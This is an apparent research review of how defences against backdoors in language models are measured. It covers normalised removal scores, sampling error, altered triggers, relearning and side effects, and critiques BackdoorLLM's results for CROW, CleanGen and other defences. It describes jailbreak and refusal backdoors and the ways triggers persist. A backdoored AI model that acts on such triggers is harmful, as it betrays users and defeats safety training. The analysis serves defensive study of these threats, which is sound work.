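A model without a backdoor may already comply with some harmful requests. In tests by Li and colleagues, the original Mistral-7B-Instruct had a jailbreak ASR of 83.21% on prompts with the trigger, even though it had not been trained to respond to the trigger. After training with the BadNets backdoor, the ASR was 89.80%. A defence that lowers the ASR to 83% may therefore have restored the model completely, even though it would look like a failure if the target were 0%.

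A normalised score takes the starting point into account:

R = (before − after) / (before − original).

All three values are ASRs on triggered prompts, measured for the backdoored, defended and original models. R is 0 if the defence leaves the ASR unchanged and 1 if it brings the ASR back to that of the original model. A negative value means the defence made the backdoor stronger. A value above 1 means the defended model shows the behaviour less often than the original did.

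For Mistral at 83%, R = (89.80 − 83.00)/(89.80 − 83.21) = 6.80/6.59 = 1.03, which is full removal. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the jailbreak ASR was 26.32% originally, 87.88% with the BadNets backdoor, and 44.44% after CleanGen was applied, so R = 43.44/61.56 = 0.71. Nearly half of the attacks still succeed, but the original model would have complied with many of the same requests.

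The baseline in this formula is open to dispute. Kim and colleagues define removal by comparison with the backdoored model when the trigger is absent, which makes a large difference for Mistral. Without the trigger, the original model complied with 84.47% of harmful requests and the BadNets model with only 57.92%, because the refusals in the attacker's training data had made the poisoned model safer than the original in ordinary use. With 57.92% as the baseline, a defended model at 83% scores (89.80 − 83.00)/(89.80 − 57.92) = 0.21, or about a fifth of full removal, although the same result counts as full removal when the original model is the baseline.

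Neither definition is wrong, but experimenters can settle much of the dispute by measuring how often the defended model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is absent. If it complies with 83% of them with or without the trigger, the backdoor is gone and the compliance comes from Mistral's weak safety training. If the rate is only 58% without the trigger, the trigger still works. *BackdoorLLM* does not report the rate without the trigger for defended models.

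Whichever baseline experimenters choose, they have to measure it in the same way as the other two values. Li and colleagues report an untriggered jailbreak rate for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct of 34.12% in their data-poisoning experiments and 68.27% in their activation-steering experiments. Both sets of experiments used AdvBench, but apparently with different numbers of requests and probably with different prompt formats. If experimenters used 68.27% as the baseline for a defence tested under the data-poisoning conditions, a mediocre defence could appear to have removed the backdoor completely.

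The score R also becomes unstable when the backdoor raises the ASR only slightly. The original and backdoored Mistral models differ by only 6.59 points. The published percentages suggest that the backdoored model was tested on about 49 prompts, in which case one response changes its ASR by 2.04 points and R by 0.31. It is therefore better to publish the three ASRs along with the score.

### Sampling error

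An ASR of 0% on a test set does not establish that the backdoor never works. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no success in 200 independent prompts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This stays above 5% as long as p is below

1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.49%.

NEEDLE achieved 0% against code backdoors with 200 prompts for each, but a backdoor that fires on one triggered prompt in 67 could also produce that result. The upper limit on the firing rate is 3.0% with 99 prompts and 14.6% with 19. The model also always chose the most probable next token in these tests, so a user who samples tokens at random might occasionally get the attacker's response on a prompt that passed.

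For other results, a Wilson interval gives a reasonable range. If a share q of n responses are successes, the 95% interval is

[q + z²/(2n) ± z · √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Applying this to *BackdoorLLM* requires knowing n. For the backdoored 7-billion Llama 2, n is almost certainly 99, but the original Llama 2 models appear to have been tested on a much smaller set. The figures for the 7-billion version are 21.05 and 26.32%, which match 4 and 5 successes out of 19, and those for the 13-billion version are 10.53 and 15.79%, which match 2 and 3. The set could be a larger multiple of 19, but then all four counts would have to be divisible by the same number. Supplementary results for a Qwen model, 84.21, 89.47 and 100%, also fit 16, 17 and 19 out of 19. The intervals below use these inferred counts.

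| Jailbreak result, with trigger | Likely count | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B | 5 of 19 | 26.3% | 11.8–48.8% |
| Original Llama-2-13B | 3 of 19 | 15.8% | 5.5–37.6% |
| Llama-2-7B with BadNets | 87 of 99 | 87.9% | 80.0–92.9% |
| Llama-2-7B with VPI | 81 of 99 | 81.8% | 73.1–88.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with BadNets, after CleanGen | 44 of 99 | 44.4% | 35.0–54.3% |
| Mistral-7B with BadNets | 44 of 49 | 89.8% | 78.2–95.6% |

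The least certain value is the original ASR of Llama-2-7B, which defines success and could plausibly be anything from 12 to 49%. If the other two values stay fixed, CleanGen's score of 0.71 could be as low as 0.57 or as high as 1.11, so it may have removed little more than half of the backdoor or all of it. The figures for activation steering are consistent with a test on 520 requests, apparently the whole of AdvBench, and put the untriggered rate of the same original model at 24.42%, with an interval of 20.9 to 28.3%. This supports a baseline of around 25% if the two experiments used a similar success test.

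For Mistral, the backdoored model's interval includes the original model's 83.21%, so the test was too small to show that the backdoor increased compliance with triggered requests.

Larger test sets would help, but the error shrinks only with the square root of their size. To measure an ASR near 85% to within three points either way, experimenters need about 544 prompts (1.96² · 0.85 · 0.15/0.03²). AdvBench is too small for this even before the attacker uses 400 of its requests for training. Comparing two defences prompt by prompt can be more sensitive than comparing their averages, because prompts on which both succeed or both fail no longer add noise. This requires experimenters to publish the individual responses.

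These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A backdoor retrained with a different random seed may respond differently to the same defence, and testing a single model on a thousand prompts would not reveal this variation.

### Altered triggers and relearned backdoors

Most tests use the exact trigger from the poisoned training data, but a backdoor can also respond to other inputs, as CBA did in *ELBA-Bench*. Iwahana and colleagues trained jailbreak backdoors with a long random string as the trigger, then tested the models on harmful requests containing "BadMagic", a word that was not used in training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33.33% of these requests, compared with 5.05% when there was no trigger. The rates were 34.34% and 14.14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 12.12% and 4.04% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

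The same experiments largely rule out the possibility that an odd word weakens refusals in Llama and Qwen even without a backdoor. When the backdoor responded to Shakespearean style instead of a random string, "BadMagic" produced compliance rates of only 9.09% in Llama and 8.08% in Qwen. This suggests that the models trained on a random string had learned to react partly to any meaningless string.

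When a trigger has a meaning, inputs with a related meaning can also activate the backdoor, as happened with the year trigger in the LessWrong post. Li and colleagues' printed sample with "Current year 2023" may be another case, unless their training data contained both years.

An attacker who knows that a defender has found the trigger could try a similar one. This is a particular concern for OSFT and NEEDLE, which receive the exact trigger and could disable it while leaving similar strings active. A better test would report ASR separately for the original trigger, versions with a changed word or digit, and unrelated strings of the same kind. Experimenters should also test the original model on all of these strings, so that they can distinguish remaining backdoor behaviour from ordinary errors.

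The prompts around the trigger should also be new, not taken from the backdoor's training data. In *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, removing 32 attention heads from Qwen left an exact-match ASR of 80.85% on training prompts and 74.22% on new ones. Testing only on the training prompts would have slightly understated the defence's effect.

A single test right after the defence also cannot show whether the backdoor will return. Users often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, which may undo a repair that suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. Checking for this requires fine-tuning the repaired model on clean data and measuring the ASR again. Kim and colleagues leave this for future work, along with testing whether an attacker can teach the repaired model the same backdoor again.

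A relearning test needs a comparison with the original model, because a model can learn a new backdoor quickly. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the BadNets jailbreak reached an ASR of 82.71% with only 100 poisoned examples, compared with 87.88% with 400. If a repaired model relearns its backdoor from 100 examples, that doesn't show whether the defence left any of the backdoor behind. The test has to use far fewer examples, so few that the original model fails to learn the backdoor from them.

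## Measuring what removal does to ordinary behaviour

A defence can lower the ASR and still leave users with a worse model. The model may lose knowledge, refuse more harmless requests or comply with more harmful ones. None of the usual metrics measures all of these changes, and several don't work for entire classes of defence.

### Perplexity

To calculate perplexity, the evaluator runs an existing text through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token before reaching it. For a text of t tokens, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the guide that Li and colleagues cite for the metric, gives the formula

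PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

The inverse of perplexity, 1/PPL, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. The refusal models in *BackdoorLLM* have an average perplexity of 7.66 without a defence, which corresponds to a mean probability of 13%. Pruning half of the weights raises the perplexity to 11.93 and lowers the mean probability to 8.4%, so perplexity does increase when the weights are seriously damaged.

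Small differences in perplexity are harder to interpret. Quantization lowers the average to 7.56, although storing the weights less precisely is unlikely to have improved the model. The score also depends on how the evaluator splits a text that is too long for the model's input. The evaluator moves a window along the text, and Hugging Face notes that windows with more overlap give the model more context and usually a better score. Two papers' perplexities are comparable only if they used the same text, tokenization and windows.

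Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model answers requests. A chat model that started refusing every recipe request might still predict the next word of an encyclopedia article as well as before.

### Why some defences cannot change it

These are the perplexities that Li and colleagues report for their refusal backdoors:

| Backdoor | No defence | Temperature 3.0 | CleanGen | Fine-tuning | CROW |
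|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.73 |
| VPI | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.64 |
| Sleeper | 7.64 | 7.64 | 7.64 | 7.64 | 7.68 |
| MTBA | 7.67 | 7.67 | 7.67 | 7.68 | 7.63 |
| CTBA | 7.59 | 7.59 | 7.59 | 7.61 | 7.64 |
| Average | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.66 |

All five averages are 7.66, but for different reasons. Fine-tuning and CROW change the weights, and their individual results move slightly. CROW's changes range from −0.08 to +0.07 and almost cancel out. The temperature and CleanGen results match the undefended ones to two decimal places on every backdoor.

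They match because these two defences act only while the model generates text. The calculation in the guide generates nothing. It reads the probabilities p_θ for a fixed text directly from the model, and neither defence changes θ. Temperature T replaces p_θ with a new distribution,

q(v) = p_θ(v)^(1/T) / Σ_w p_θ(w)^(1/T),

but only when the software picks the next token v. The sum runs over all possible tokens w. Since q does not appear in the perplexity formula, the result would be 7.66 at any temperature.

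A temperature of 3.0 can have a large effect. If a model gives 90% to the right token and spreads the other 10% evenly over 1,000 wrong ones, the right token's probability falls to about 2% at T = 3. Generation software often samples only from the most probable tokens. With a limit of 50, the right token would keep about 30%, which is still low enough to ruin most answers within a few words.

CleanGen can also change ordinary answers. At the threshold Li and colleagues chose, it replaces a token when the suspicious model assigns that token at least 20 times the probability the reference model does. This can happen on a prompt without a trigger, for instance when the suspicious model has learned a name that the reference model hasn't. Li and colleagues report that CleanGen removes refusal backdoors without increasing perplexity, but their way of measuring perplexity could not have shown an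 increase.

In the jailbreak results, CleanGen's perplexities differ from the undefended ones by up to 0.03 on three of the five backdoors. They should be identical, because the weights and the text are the same. A repeated run with slightly different numerical settings might explain the differences, which are too small to matter. The temperature figures again match the undefended ones exactly.

Evaluators could instead measure the perplexity of the defended model's own output, as Li and colleagues did when they chose the strength of their activation-steering attack. Gibberish would score badly, but a model that answered every request with the same fluent apology would score very well, so evaluators would also need to test the answers themselves.

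### Accuracy, knowledge and reasoning

Clean accuracy comes from research on classifiers, where one task is all that the model does. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, report a clean accuracy of about 99% for their defence and also check that it preserves the owner's watermark, a hidden signature that proves who made the model. For a general chat model, high accuracy on one task says little about the others, so evaluators use broader benchmarks:

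- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, computer science and American history. It mainly tests knowledge.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words. The model has to write out several steps, and one wrong step usually spoils the answer.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

Kim and colleagues combine such scores into an average relative loss. If B_k is the backdoored model's score on benchmark k, D_k is the defended model's score and there are K benchmarks,

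capability loss = (100/K) · Σ_k (B_k − D_k)/B_k.

A negative value means the scores improved on average, but small gains on some benchmarks can offset a serious loss on another. Relative losses also understate damage on multiple-choice tests, because guessing earns points. MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. A fall from 46% to 40% is a relative loss of 13%, but it removes 29% of the model's advantage over guessing.

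Evaluation software often scores multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, without having the model write anything. Like perplexity, these scores can't be used to measure the effect of CleanGen or a change of temperature. To test an inference-time defence, evaluators have to keep it on while the model writes its answers. GSM8K and IFEval suit this because they require written answers.

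Unlike these benchmarks, MT-Bench tests whether the model is pleasant or useful in conversation. It has 80 two-part questions, and another language model scores the answers from 1 to 10. Such a score can show that a model has become evasive, as the helpfulness score did for BEEAR. With so few questions, small differences are unreliable. Language model judges can also give higher scores to long answers or answers that resemble their own, a risk that *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* acknowledges for its own scores.

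### Refusals of harmful requests

A repaired model may be as capable as before but less safe. To measure this, evaluators send it harmful requests without the trigger and calculate

change in harmful-response rate = H(θ′) − H(θ),

where H is the percentage of requests that receive a harmful response. With the 749 requests that Kim and colleagues use, a rate of 20% has a sampling error of about three points either way, so a change of one or two points in a single model means little. As with the ASR on jailbreak backdoors, a low rate is good news only if the model still answers harmless requests.

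Removing a backdoor can weaken a model's refusals because the model may represent the backdoor and its safety behaviour in overlapping ways. Kim and colleagues tested this on Gemma with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor. When they edited the weights to remove only the backdoor direction, the attack success rate fell to 5.5%, but harmful responses rose by 14.01 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.62 points, and the full NEEDLE method, which protects four directions, reduced it to 5.83 points.

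Training against a refusal backdoor creates a more obvious conflict, because OSFT teaches the model to answer requests it had learned to refuse, and the model may then also answer requests it ought to refuse. In the same comparison, OSFT cut the ASR of all four refusal backdoors to 0.50%, but harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 points. Neither perplexity nor MMLU would have revealed that increase.

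### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions have changed, whether or not the change is an improvement. Kim and colleagues average it over the n tokens of responses to clean prompts:

KL = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σ_v p_θ(v | x, y₍<i₎) · log [ p_θ(v | x, y₍<i₎) / p_θ′(v | x, y₍<i₎) ].

Here x is the prompt, y₍<i₎ is the response before token i, and v runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 only if the backdoored model θ and the defended model θ′ give identical probabilities. If the defence changes the probabilities of the only two possible tokens from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the divergence at that position is 0.12.

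KL divergence detects changes that perplexity misses. A defence can make some tokens of a text more predictable and others less so without changing the text's perplexity. The divergence at each position is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel out.

KL divergence rises even when a defence improves the model, for example by restoring arithmetic ability that backdoor training had reduced. Averaging over tokens can also hide an important change. A refusal usually depends on the first few words, but a divergence of 3 on the first token of a 200-token response adds only 0.015 to the average. If evaluators read the probabilities directly from the weights, the divergence for an inference-time defence will be exactly 0, however much the defence changes the text.

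### Added time and memory

Inference-time defences add a cost to every answer. A simple measure is

time ratio = (seconds per token with the defence) / (seconds per token without it).

A ratio of 1.5 means that users wait 50% longer. The ratio depends on the hardware and the length of the responses, and it does not include memory use. CleanGen must hold two models in memory, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes as doubling the computational overhead. Memory use does roughly double if the models are the same size, but the time need not, because the reference model can check several proposed tokens at once. Li and colleagues have it check four at a time.

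Methods that change the weights normally have a ratio of about 1. Their extra computation happens during training, and the amount can vary greatly between methods. Fine-tuning on 100 examples takes minutes, whereas BD-VAX has to train several copies of the model. A fair comparison would report this one-off computation separately, because its importance depends on how long the model will be in use.

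### What CROW and CleanGen cost in one large test

The most extensive measurements of how much these two defences harm ordinary behaviour come from *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, a February 2026 study with more than 1,000 evaluations. In the study, the attacker is the company or group that builds the model and wants it to spread an opinion. This attacker controls all of the training data, so it can use far more poisoned examples than an outsider could slip in.

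The study describes a defence's results from the attacker's point of view. A backdoor has high resistance if it still works after the defence. It has high costliness if removing it leaves the model much worse than one that never had a backdoor.

The backdoors make Llama-2-7B-Chat positive or negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The study implants them in five ways:

- CBA uses a split trigger, as in *ELBA-Bench*.
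- EmbedX adjusts the embeddings of ordinary words until they work like a trigger that it has learned by optimisation.
- VPI, here in its original topic-triggered form, learns from biased answers by GPT-4.
- SFT also reacts to the topic, but fine-tunes the model on biased answers by Llama 2.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer a biased answer about the topic to its ordinary one.

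Poisoned examples make up 5, 33, 50 or 100% of the training data. In half of the tests, the poisoned answer begins with the model's normal answer and then adds the biased one, which might tie the backdoor more closely to useful behaviour. The study then applies CROW or CleanGen with their developers' published settings. GPT-5-nano rates each response's negativity, rescaled to 0–1, and MMLU measures utility. The original model scores 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU.

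The next table gives results for the negative backdoors trained without the added normal answer. Each figure is an average over three topics and four poisoning levels, recalculated from the individual results because several printed averages are wrong. For example, the printed MMLU averages for SFT and DPO after CleanGen are 0.24 or 0.25, although every individual score is between 0.44 and 0.48.

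| Backdoor | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SFT | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

CleanGen brings negativity almost back to its original level for all five types of backdoor and also restores the MMLU score. CROW removes the SFT backdoor but lowers the MMLU score from 0.43 to 0.32, which is two thirds of the way from the original score down to guessing. Against VPI, CROW lowers the score by six points without removing any of the backdoor.

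CleanGen's test was unusually favourable, however, because its reference model was the original Llama 2. A defender who had that model could use it instead of the suspicious one. With a different reference model, CleanGen might restore less of the original behaviour.

After CROW, two of the positive DPO models in the study score 0.11 and 0.12 on MMLU. A model that had only forgotten the answers would score about 0.25 by guessing, so these models probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring software could read. That is still a serious fault, but the score alone does not distinguish it from lost knowledge.

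We can learn less about removal from the positive backdoors because they barely worked: their average negativity was 0.11 to 0.15, close to the original 0.13. On these models, CROW sometimes introduced a new bias. One DPO model's score on abortion rose from 0.15 to 0.36 after the defence. MMLU would not detect such a change of opinion, so evaluations of defences against biased models need to include a test of opinions when they measure side effects.

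### Did backdoor training improve the models?

The study suggests that losses under CROW were heavy because backdoor training had improved the models' MMLU performance, and CROW removed that improvement along with the backdoor, since both depended on the same weights. After CleanGen, some SFT and DPO models scored 0.47 or 0.48, slightly above the original model. CleanGen's replacement tokens come from the original model, so the study infers that CleanGen left these models' tokens alone and that the higher scores came from backdoor training.

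The study's own figures contradict this. None of the 7-billion-parameter models scored above 0.46 after backdoor training, and the SFT models averaged 0.43. Their scores would not have changed if CleanGen had left their tokens alone. One DPO model with a negative bias about Biden scored 0.21 without CleanGen and 0.47 with it, so CleanGen must have changed many of its answers.

Even if backdoor training had raised the scores, removing that gain would only return a model to the original score of about 0.46. The SFT models fell to 0.32, so CROW must have damaged abilities that the original model already had.

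A simpler explanation is that CROW, at the published setting, harms this model whether or not it has a backdoor. Applying CROW to the original Llama 2 would test this, and a similar control has been proposed by Xu and colleagues for image classifiers. If the original also fell to about 0.40, CROW itself would account for most of the loss in the CBA, EmbedX and VPI models. The further losses in the SFT and DPO models would still need an explanation, and the study's idea might be partly right there. Backdoor training may have changed weights that MMLU performance depends on, without improving them. The scores slightly above 0.46 with CleanGen may occur because two models that make different mistakes can sometimes do better together than either does alone.

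### Original or backdoored model as the yardstick

The same result can count as damage or as an improvement, depending on the model that evaluators compare it with. Let U₀, U_b and U_d be the utility of the original, backdoored and defended models. Then

U₀ − U_d = (U₀ − U_b) + (U_b − U_d).

The left side is the total loss. On the right, the first term is the damage from backdoor training and the second is the damage from the defence. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses the total to measure harm, while Kim and colleagues report the second term.

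For the DPO models in the table, the total loss after CROW is 0.17, but 0.10 of that had occurred before CROW ran, so CROW is responsible for only 0.07. The choice of baseline matters more for one model with a negative bias about Biden, trained entirely on poisoned examples. It scored 0.19 before CROW and 0.27 after it, which is a loss of 0.19 compared with the original model but a gain of 0.08 compared with the backdoored model.

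The original model is the better baseline for deciding whether the repaired model is good enough to use, while the backdoored model is better for judging what the defence did. But the backdoored model is a poor baseline for safety if some of its refusals of harmful requests come from the backdoor. Experimenters have all three models and can report all three scores, but in practice a defender usually has only the backdoored model.

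### Curves instead of single results

Each strength setting of a defence, such as the size of the penalty in CROW, produces an attack success rate and a level of utility. If a comparison tests only one setting per defence, its ranking may reflect the choice of settings as much as the quality of the defences.

The bias study tested CROW at only one setting, so its results don't show whether CROW can remove the bias and preserve ordinary behaviour in either the SFT or the VPI models. The SFT models ended with a negativity of 0.12, slightly below the original 0.13, so a weaker penalty might have removed the bias with less damage to ordinary behaviour. The VPI models kept their bias. A stronger penalty might have removed it, but these models had already lost six points on MMLU.

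A curve of ASR against utility would. Evaluators run each defence at several strengths and then compare the lowest ASR that it achieves within a fixed limit on lost utility, ε:

ASR*(ε) = min ASR(s), over all settings s with U₀ − U(s) ≤ ε.

If one defence has the lower ASR* at every limit, it is the better choice for anyone who accepts these two measures. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much utility the user is willing to lose. A combined score, such as a geometric mean of utility and protection, fixes that trade-off in advance for every user.

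Safety needs its own curve because it does not always track capability. When Kim and colleagues extended NEEDLE's edits on Gemma from layers 12–34 to all 34 layers, the ASR of the insult backdoor fell from 3% to 0% and the capability loss grew from 0.21% to 4.05%, but the rise in harmful responses shrank from 5.83 to 2.08 points. A user who cares mostly about safety might prefer editing all 34 layers despite the greater capability loss.

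The curves also depend on a measure of damage to ordinary behaviour that changes with the setting. If damage is measured by perplexity, a temperature search like that of Li and colleagues does not penalise settings at which the model writes nonsense.

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), and so cannot pick the setting with the best trade-off between ASR and utility. They can only measure utility and stop when the loss becomes too large. A realistic test would therefore fix the setting first, using a limit on lost utility or a separate set of backdoors, and then measure the ASR on the backdoors used to compare methods.

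## What BackdoorLLM's comparison of seven defences found

In *BackdoorLLM*, CROW and CleanGen removed most of the refusal backdoors, but only CleanGen had a clear effect on the jailbreak backdoors. Li and colleagues released the seven defences in May 2025 and added the results to their paper in a revision that month. They tested the defences only on copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each backdoored with one of the five data-poisoning attacks to cause either targeted refusal or jailbreaking. They did not test combinations of defences, such as CROW followed by CleanGen.

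### Settings

| Defence | Setting | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Three passes at a learning rate of 0.0001 | 100 clean Alpaca examples |
| Quantization | Four-bit integers (INT4) | Nothing |
| Pruning (Wanda) | Removes half of the weights, four in each group of eight | Wikipedia text |
| Decoding temperature | 3.0 for refusal, 0.5 for jailbreaking | Nothing |
| CleanGen | Suspicion threshold of 20, four tokens checked at a time | A reference model |
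| CROW | Penalty coefficient of 11 | Clean examples |
| GPT-Judge | GPT-4 decides whether an input contains a trigger | Access to GPT-4 |

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it acts on while the model processes the Wikipedia text. It will not find the weights a backdoor depends on if they are also active on ordinary text.

BackdoorLLM's setting for CROW favours the method on refusal but not on jailbreaking. Li and colleagues use a coefficient of 11 for both goals and write that earlier work recommends it. But *CROW* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, uses 11 only for refusal backdoors and 5.5 for its other tasks, and it does not test jailbreak backdoors. The refusal test therefore used a value already chosen for the same attacks on the same model, while the value for jailbreaking was a guess.

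Li and colleagues don't identify the reference model they used for CleanGen, describing it only as a safety reference model. At a threshold of 20, CleanGen keeps a token to which the suspicious model gives a probability of 100% if the reference model gives it a probability above 5%. CleanGen would therefore let more of a jailbreak answer through if its reference model refused harmful requests less firmly.

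### Average results

The table gives the average ASR that Li and colleagues report over the five attacks. The jailbreaking figure with no defence is almost certainly wrong, for reasons explained below.

| Defence | Targeted refusal (%) | Jailbreaking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 96.14 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.99 | 83.82 |
| Quantization | 81.50 | 83.03 |
| Pruning | 27.20 | 85.66 |
| Decoding temperature | 18.05 | 83.57 |
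| CROW | 4.66 | 85.62 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 | 42.22 |

The defences differ greatly on refusal, where quantization does almost nothing and CROW and CleanGen work best. On jailbreaking, five of the six defences score within three points of one another.

### The refusal backdoors one by one

| Attack | None | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Pruning | Temperature | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
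| BadNets | 94.50 | 70.11 | 97.92 | 22.00 | 21.47 | 11.65 | 0.13 |
| VPI | 98.99 | 11.20 | 95.42 | 29.50 | 21.20 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Sleeper | 54.91 | 8.50 | 43.17 | 3.50 | 9.57 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| MTBA | 89.90 | 62.50 | 93.16 | 32.50 | 18.32 | 5.88 | 0.11 |
| CTBA | 82.16 | 37.66 | 77.84 | 48.50 | 19.68 | 3.21 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning nearly removes the VPI backdoor but leaves most of the BadNets backdoor intact, so its average of 37.99% doesn't represent either result. Trigger position may be one reason for the difference. Fine-tuning works best on VPI and Sleeper, whose triggers always appear at the start of the prompt, while the BadNets trigger can appear anywhere. But the trigger strings also differ, and Li and colleagues did not test the same string in both positions.

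Before any defence, the Sleeper backdoor was weak, with an ASR of 54.91%, and only BadNets and VPI fired on more than 90% of triggered prompts. The defences rank in the same order if the comparison includes only those two backdoors, with CROW at 7.11% and the temperature change at 21.34%.

The results for pruning and temperature probably look better than they should, because a model that writes nonsense also produces no refusal phrases.

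### CleanGen's refusal figures

The CleanGen column contains numbers, such as an ASR of 0.03%, that cannot be percentages of this test set. Li and colleagues report 200 test instructions for refusal, so a single refusal would raise the ASR by 0.5 points. An ASR of 0.03% would require about 3,000 prompts. Averaging over many runs probably doesn't explain this, because they measured ASR at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable token and repeated runs should give nearly identical answers.

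The most likely explanation is that these five values are fractions, while the rest of the table is in percent. CleanGen's ASRs would then be 13, 3, 4, 11 and 12%, with an average of 8.6% instead of 0.09%. This would still be a good result, but CROW would have the lower ASR on all five backdoors and replace CleanGen as the best defence against refusal. The order of the two methods on refusal will remain uncertain until someone publishes the individual responses or repeats the test.

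### The wrong baseline for jailbreaking

The undefended jailbreak ASRs in BackdoorLLM's defence table seem to come from the wrong column. They are 100.00, 95.45, 98.81, 87.50 and 98.94% for the five attacks. The same numbers appear in the same order in the paper's table of attack results, as the ASRs for sentiment misclassification, the task of mislabelling film reviews. In that table, the jailbreaking ASRs for this model average only 84.24%. The undefended figures account for almost all of the improvement in the defence table, where every defence lowers the jailbreak ASR by at least ten points.

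The size of the test set supports this reading. The jailbreaking test probably had 99 prompts. Only one of the five undefended figures, 100.00%, matches a whole number of successes out of 99, while all ten figures for quantization and pruning do.

Li and colleagues' commentary also fits the lower baseline. They write that some defences, including CROW and fine-tuning, led to a higher jailbreak ASR than no defence. This is correct if the defended results are compared with the undefended ones in the jailbreaking column of the attack table. CROW then has a higher ASR than the undefended model on every attack except BadNets, and fine-tuning has a higher ASR on at least Sleeper and CTBA. Within the defence table, however, all 30 defended results are below the undefended result for the same attack.

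| Defence | Jailbreak ASR (%) | Change from 96.14 (points) | Change from 84.24 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 83.82 | −12.32 | −0.42 |
| Quantization | 83.03 | −13.11 | −1.21 |
| Pruning | 85.66 | −10.48 | +1.42 |
| Decoding temperature | 83.57 | −12.57 | −0.67 |
| CROW | 85.62 | −10.52 | +1.38 |
| CleanGen | 42.22 | −53.92 | −42.02 |

With the corrected baseline, only CleanGen has a clear effect. The other five averages are within 1.5 points of 84.24%, and with 99 prompts, a 1.5-point difference is only one or two responses per backdoor. CleanGen lowers the ASR to between 35.35% (VPI) and 53.54% (CTBA). On average, that is roughly 73% of the way back to the original model's ASR, which is itself uncertain.

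Another table in the paper, which shows how jailbreak ASR grows with the number of poisoned examples, complicates the correction. At 400 examples, it gives the expected 87.88% for BadNets, but its figures for VPI (89.47%) and Sleeper (94.85%) are several points higher than those in the main attack table. The VPI figure is identical to one that Li and colleagues report for a Qwen model, so it may be another copying error. If all three numbers were right, the undefended average for these attacks would be 90.73%, and the five weaker defences would lower it by six to eight points, compared with 51 for CleanGen. The weaker defences may therefore help slightly, but CleanGen leads with either baseline.

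Li and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS in December 2025. No correction appears on the conference's page or in the university's record of the accepted paper, and the preprint's last listed revision is from May 2025. The conference slides, *Backdoors on LLMs* (2025), still list the lack of effective defences against jailbreak backdoors as an open problem. That conclusion holds with either baseline and is stronger with the lower one.

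### Is a fixed reply easier to remove?

Li and colleagues suggest that the refusal backdoors are easier to remove than the jailbreak backdoors because the triggered model always gives nearly the same reply, which a defence can learn to suppress or overwrite. A jailbroken model gives a different answer to every harmful request, so a defence has no single response to target.

CROW's results fit this explanation well, with an ASR of 4.66% on refusal and 85.62% on jailbreaking. The poor results of CROW and CleanGen in *AutoBackdoor* also give some support, because the open-ended goals there do not depend on the model refusing harmful requests.

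But a fixed reply doesn't by itself make a backdoor easy to remove. All five refusal backdoors share the same reply, and quantization barely weakens any of them. Fine-tuning leaves about 74% of the original ASR on BadNets but only 11% on VPI, so the trigger, or the way the model has learned it, must matter as well.

The two goals also require different behaviour from a repaired model. The 100 Alpaca examples demonstrate answering everyday requests, which is what a model should do once a refusal backdoor is removed. They do little to teach it to refuse harmful requests, as it should after a jailbreak backdoor is removed. Fine-tuning could therefore succeed on one goal and fail on the other even if both backdoors used equally varied replies.

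The two goals are scored in opposite directions, which can widen the gap further. A defence that makes the model less likely to refuse in general will score well on refusal and badly on jailbreaking, even if it does nothing to the trigger.

A better experiment would keep the backdoor's goal the same and change only the wording of its replies. One refusal backdoor would give the standard apology, and another, with the same trigger and requests, would give hundreds of differently worded refusals. If defences removed the first much more easily, the fixed reply would be the cause. The reverse experiment, a jailbreak backdoor whose answers always open with the same sentence, would help show whether CROW fails because of the varied text or because of the harmful requests.

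### Does fine-tuning weaken the model's refusals?

Li and colleagues also propose that fine-tuning can make a jailbreak backdoor more effective by weakening the model's safety training. This is plausible, because when Kim and colleagues used OSFT to train refusal backdoors out of Gemma, the model gave harmful responses to many more requests without the trigger.

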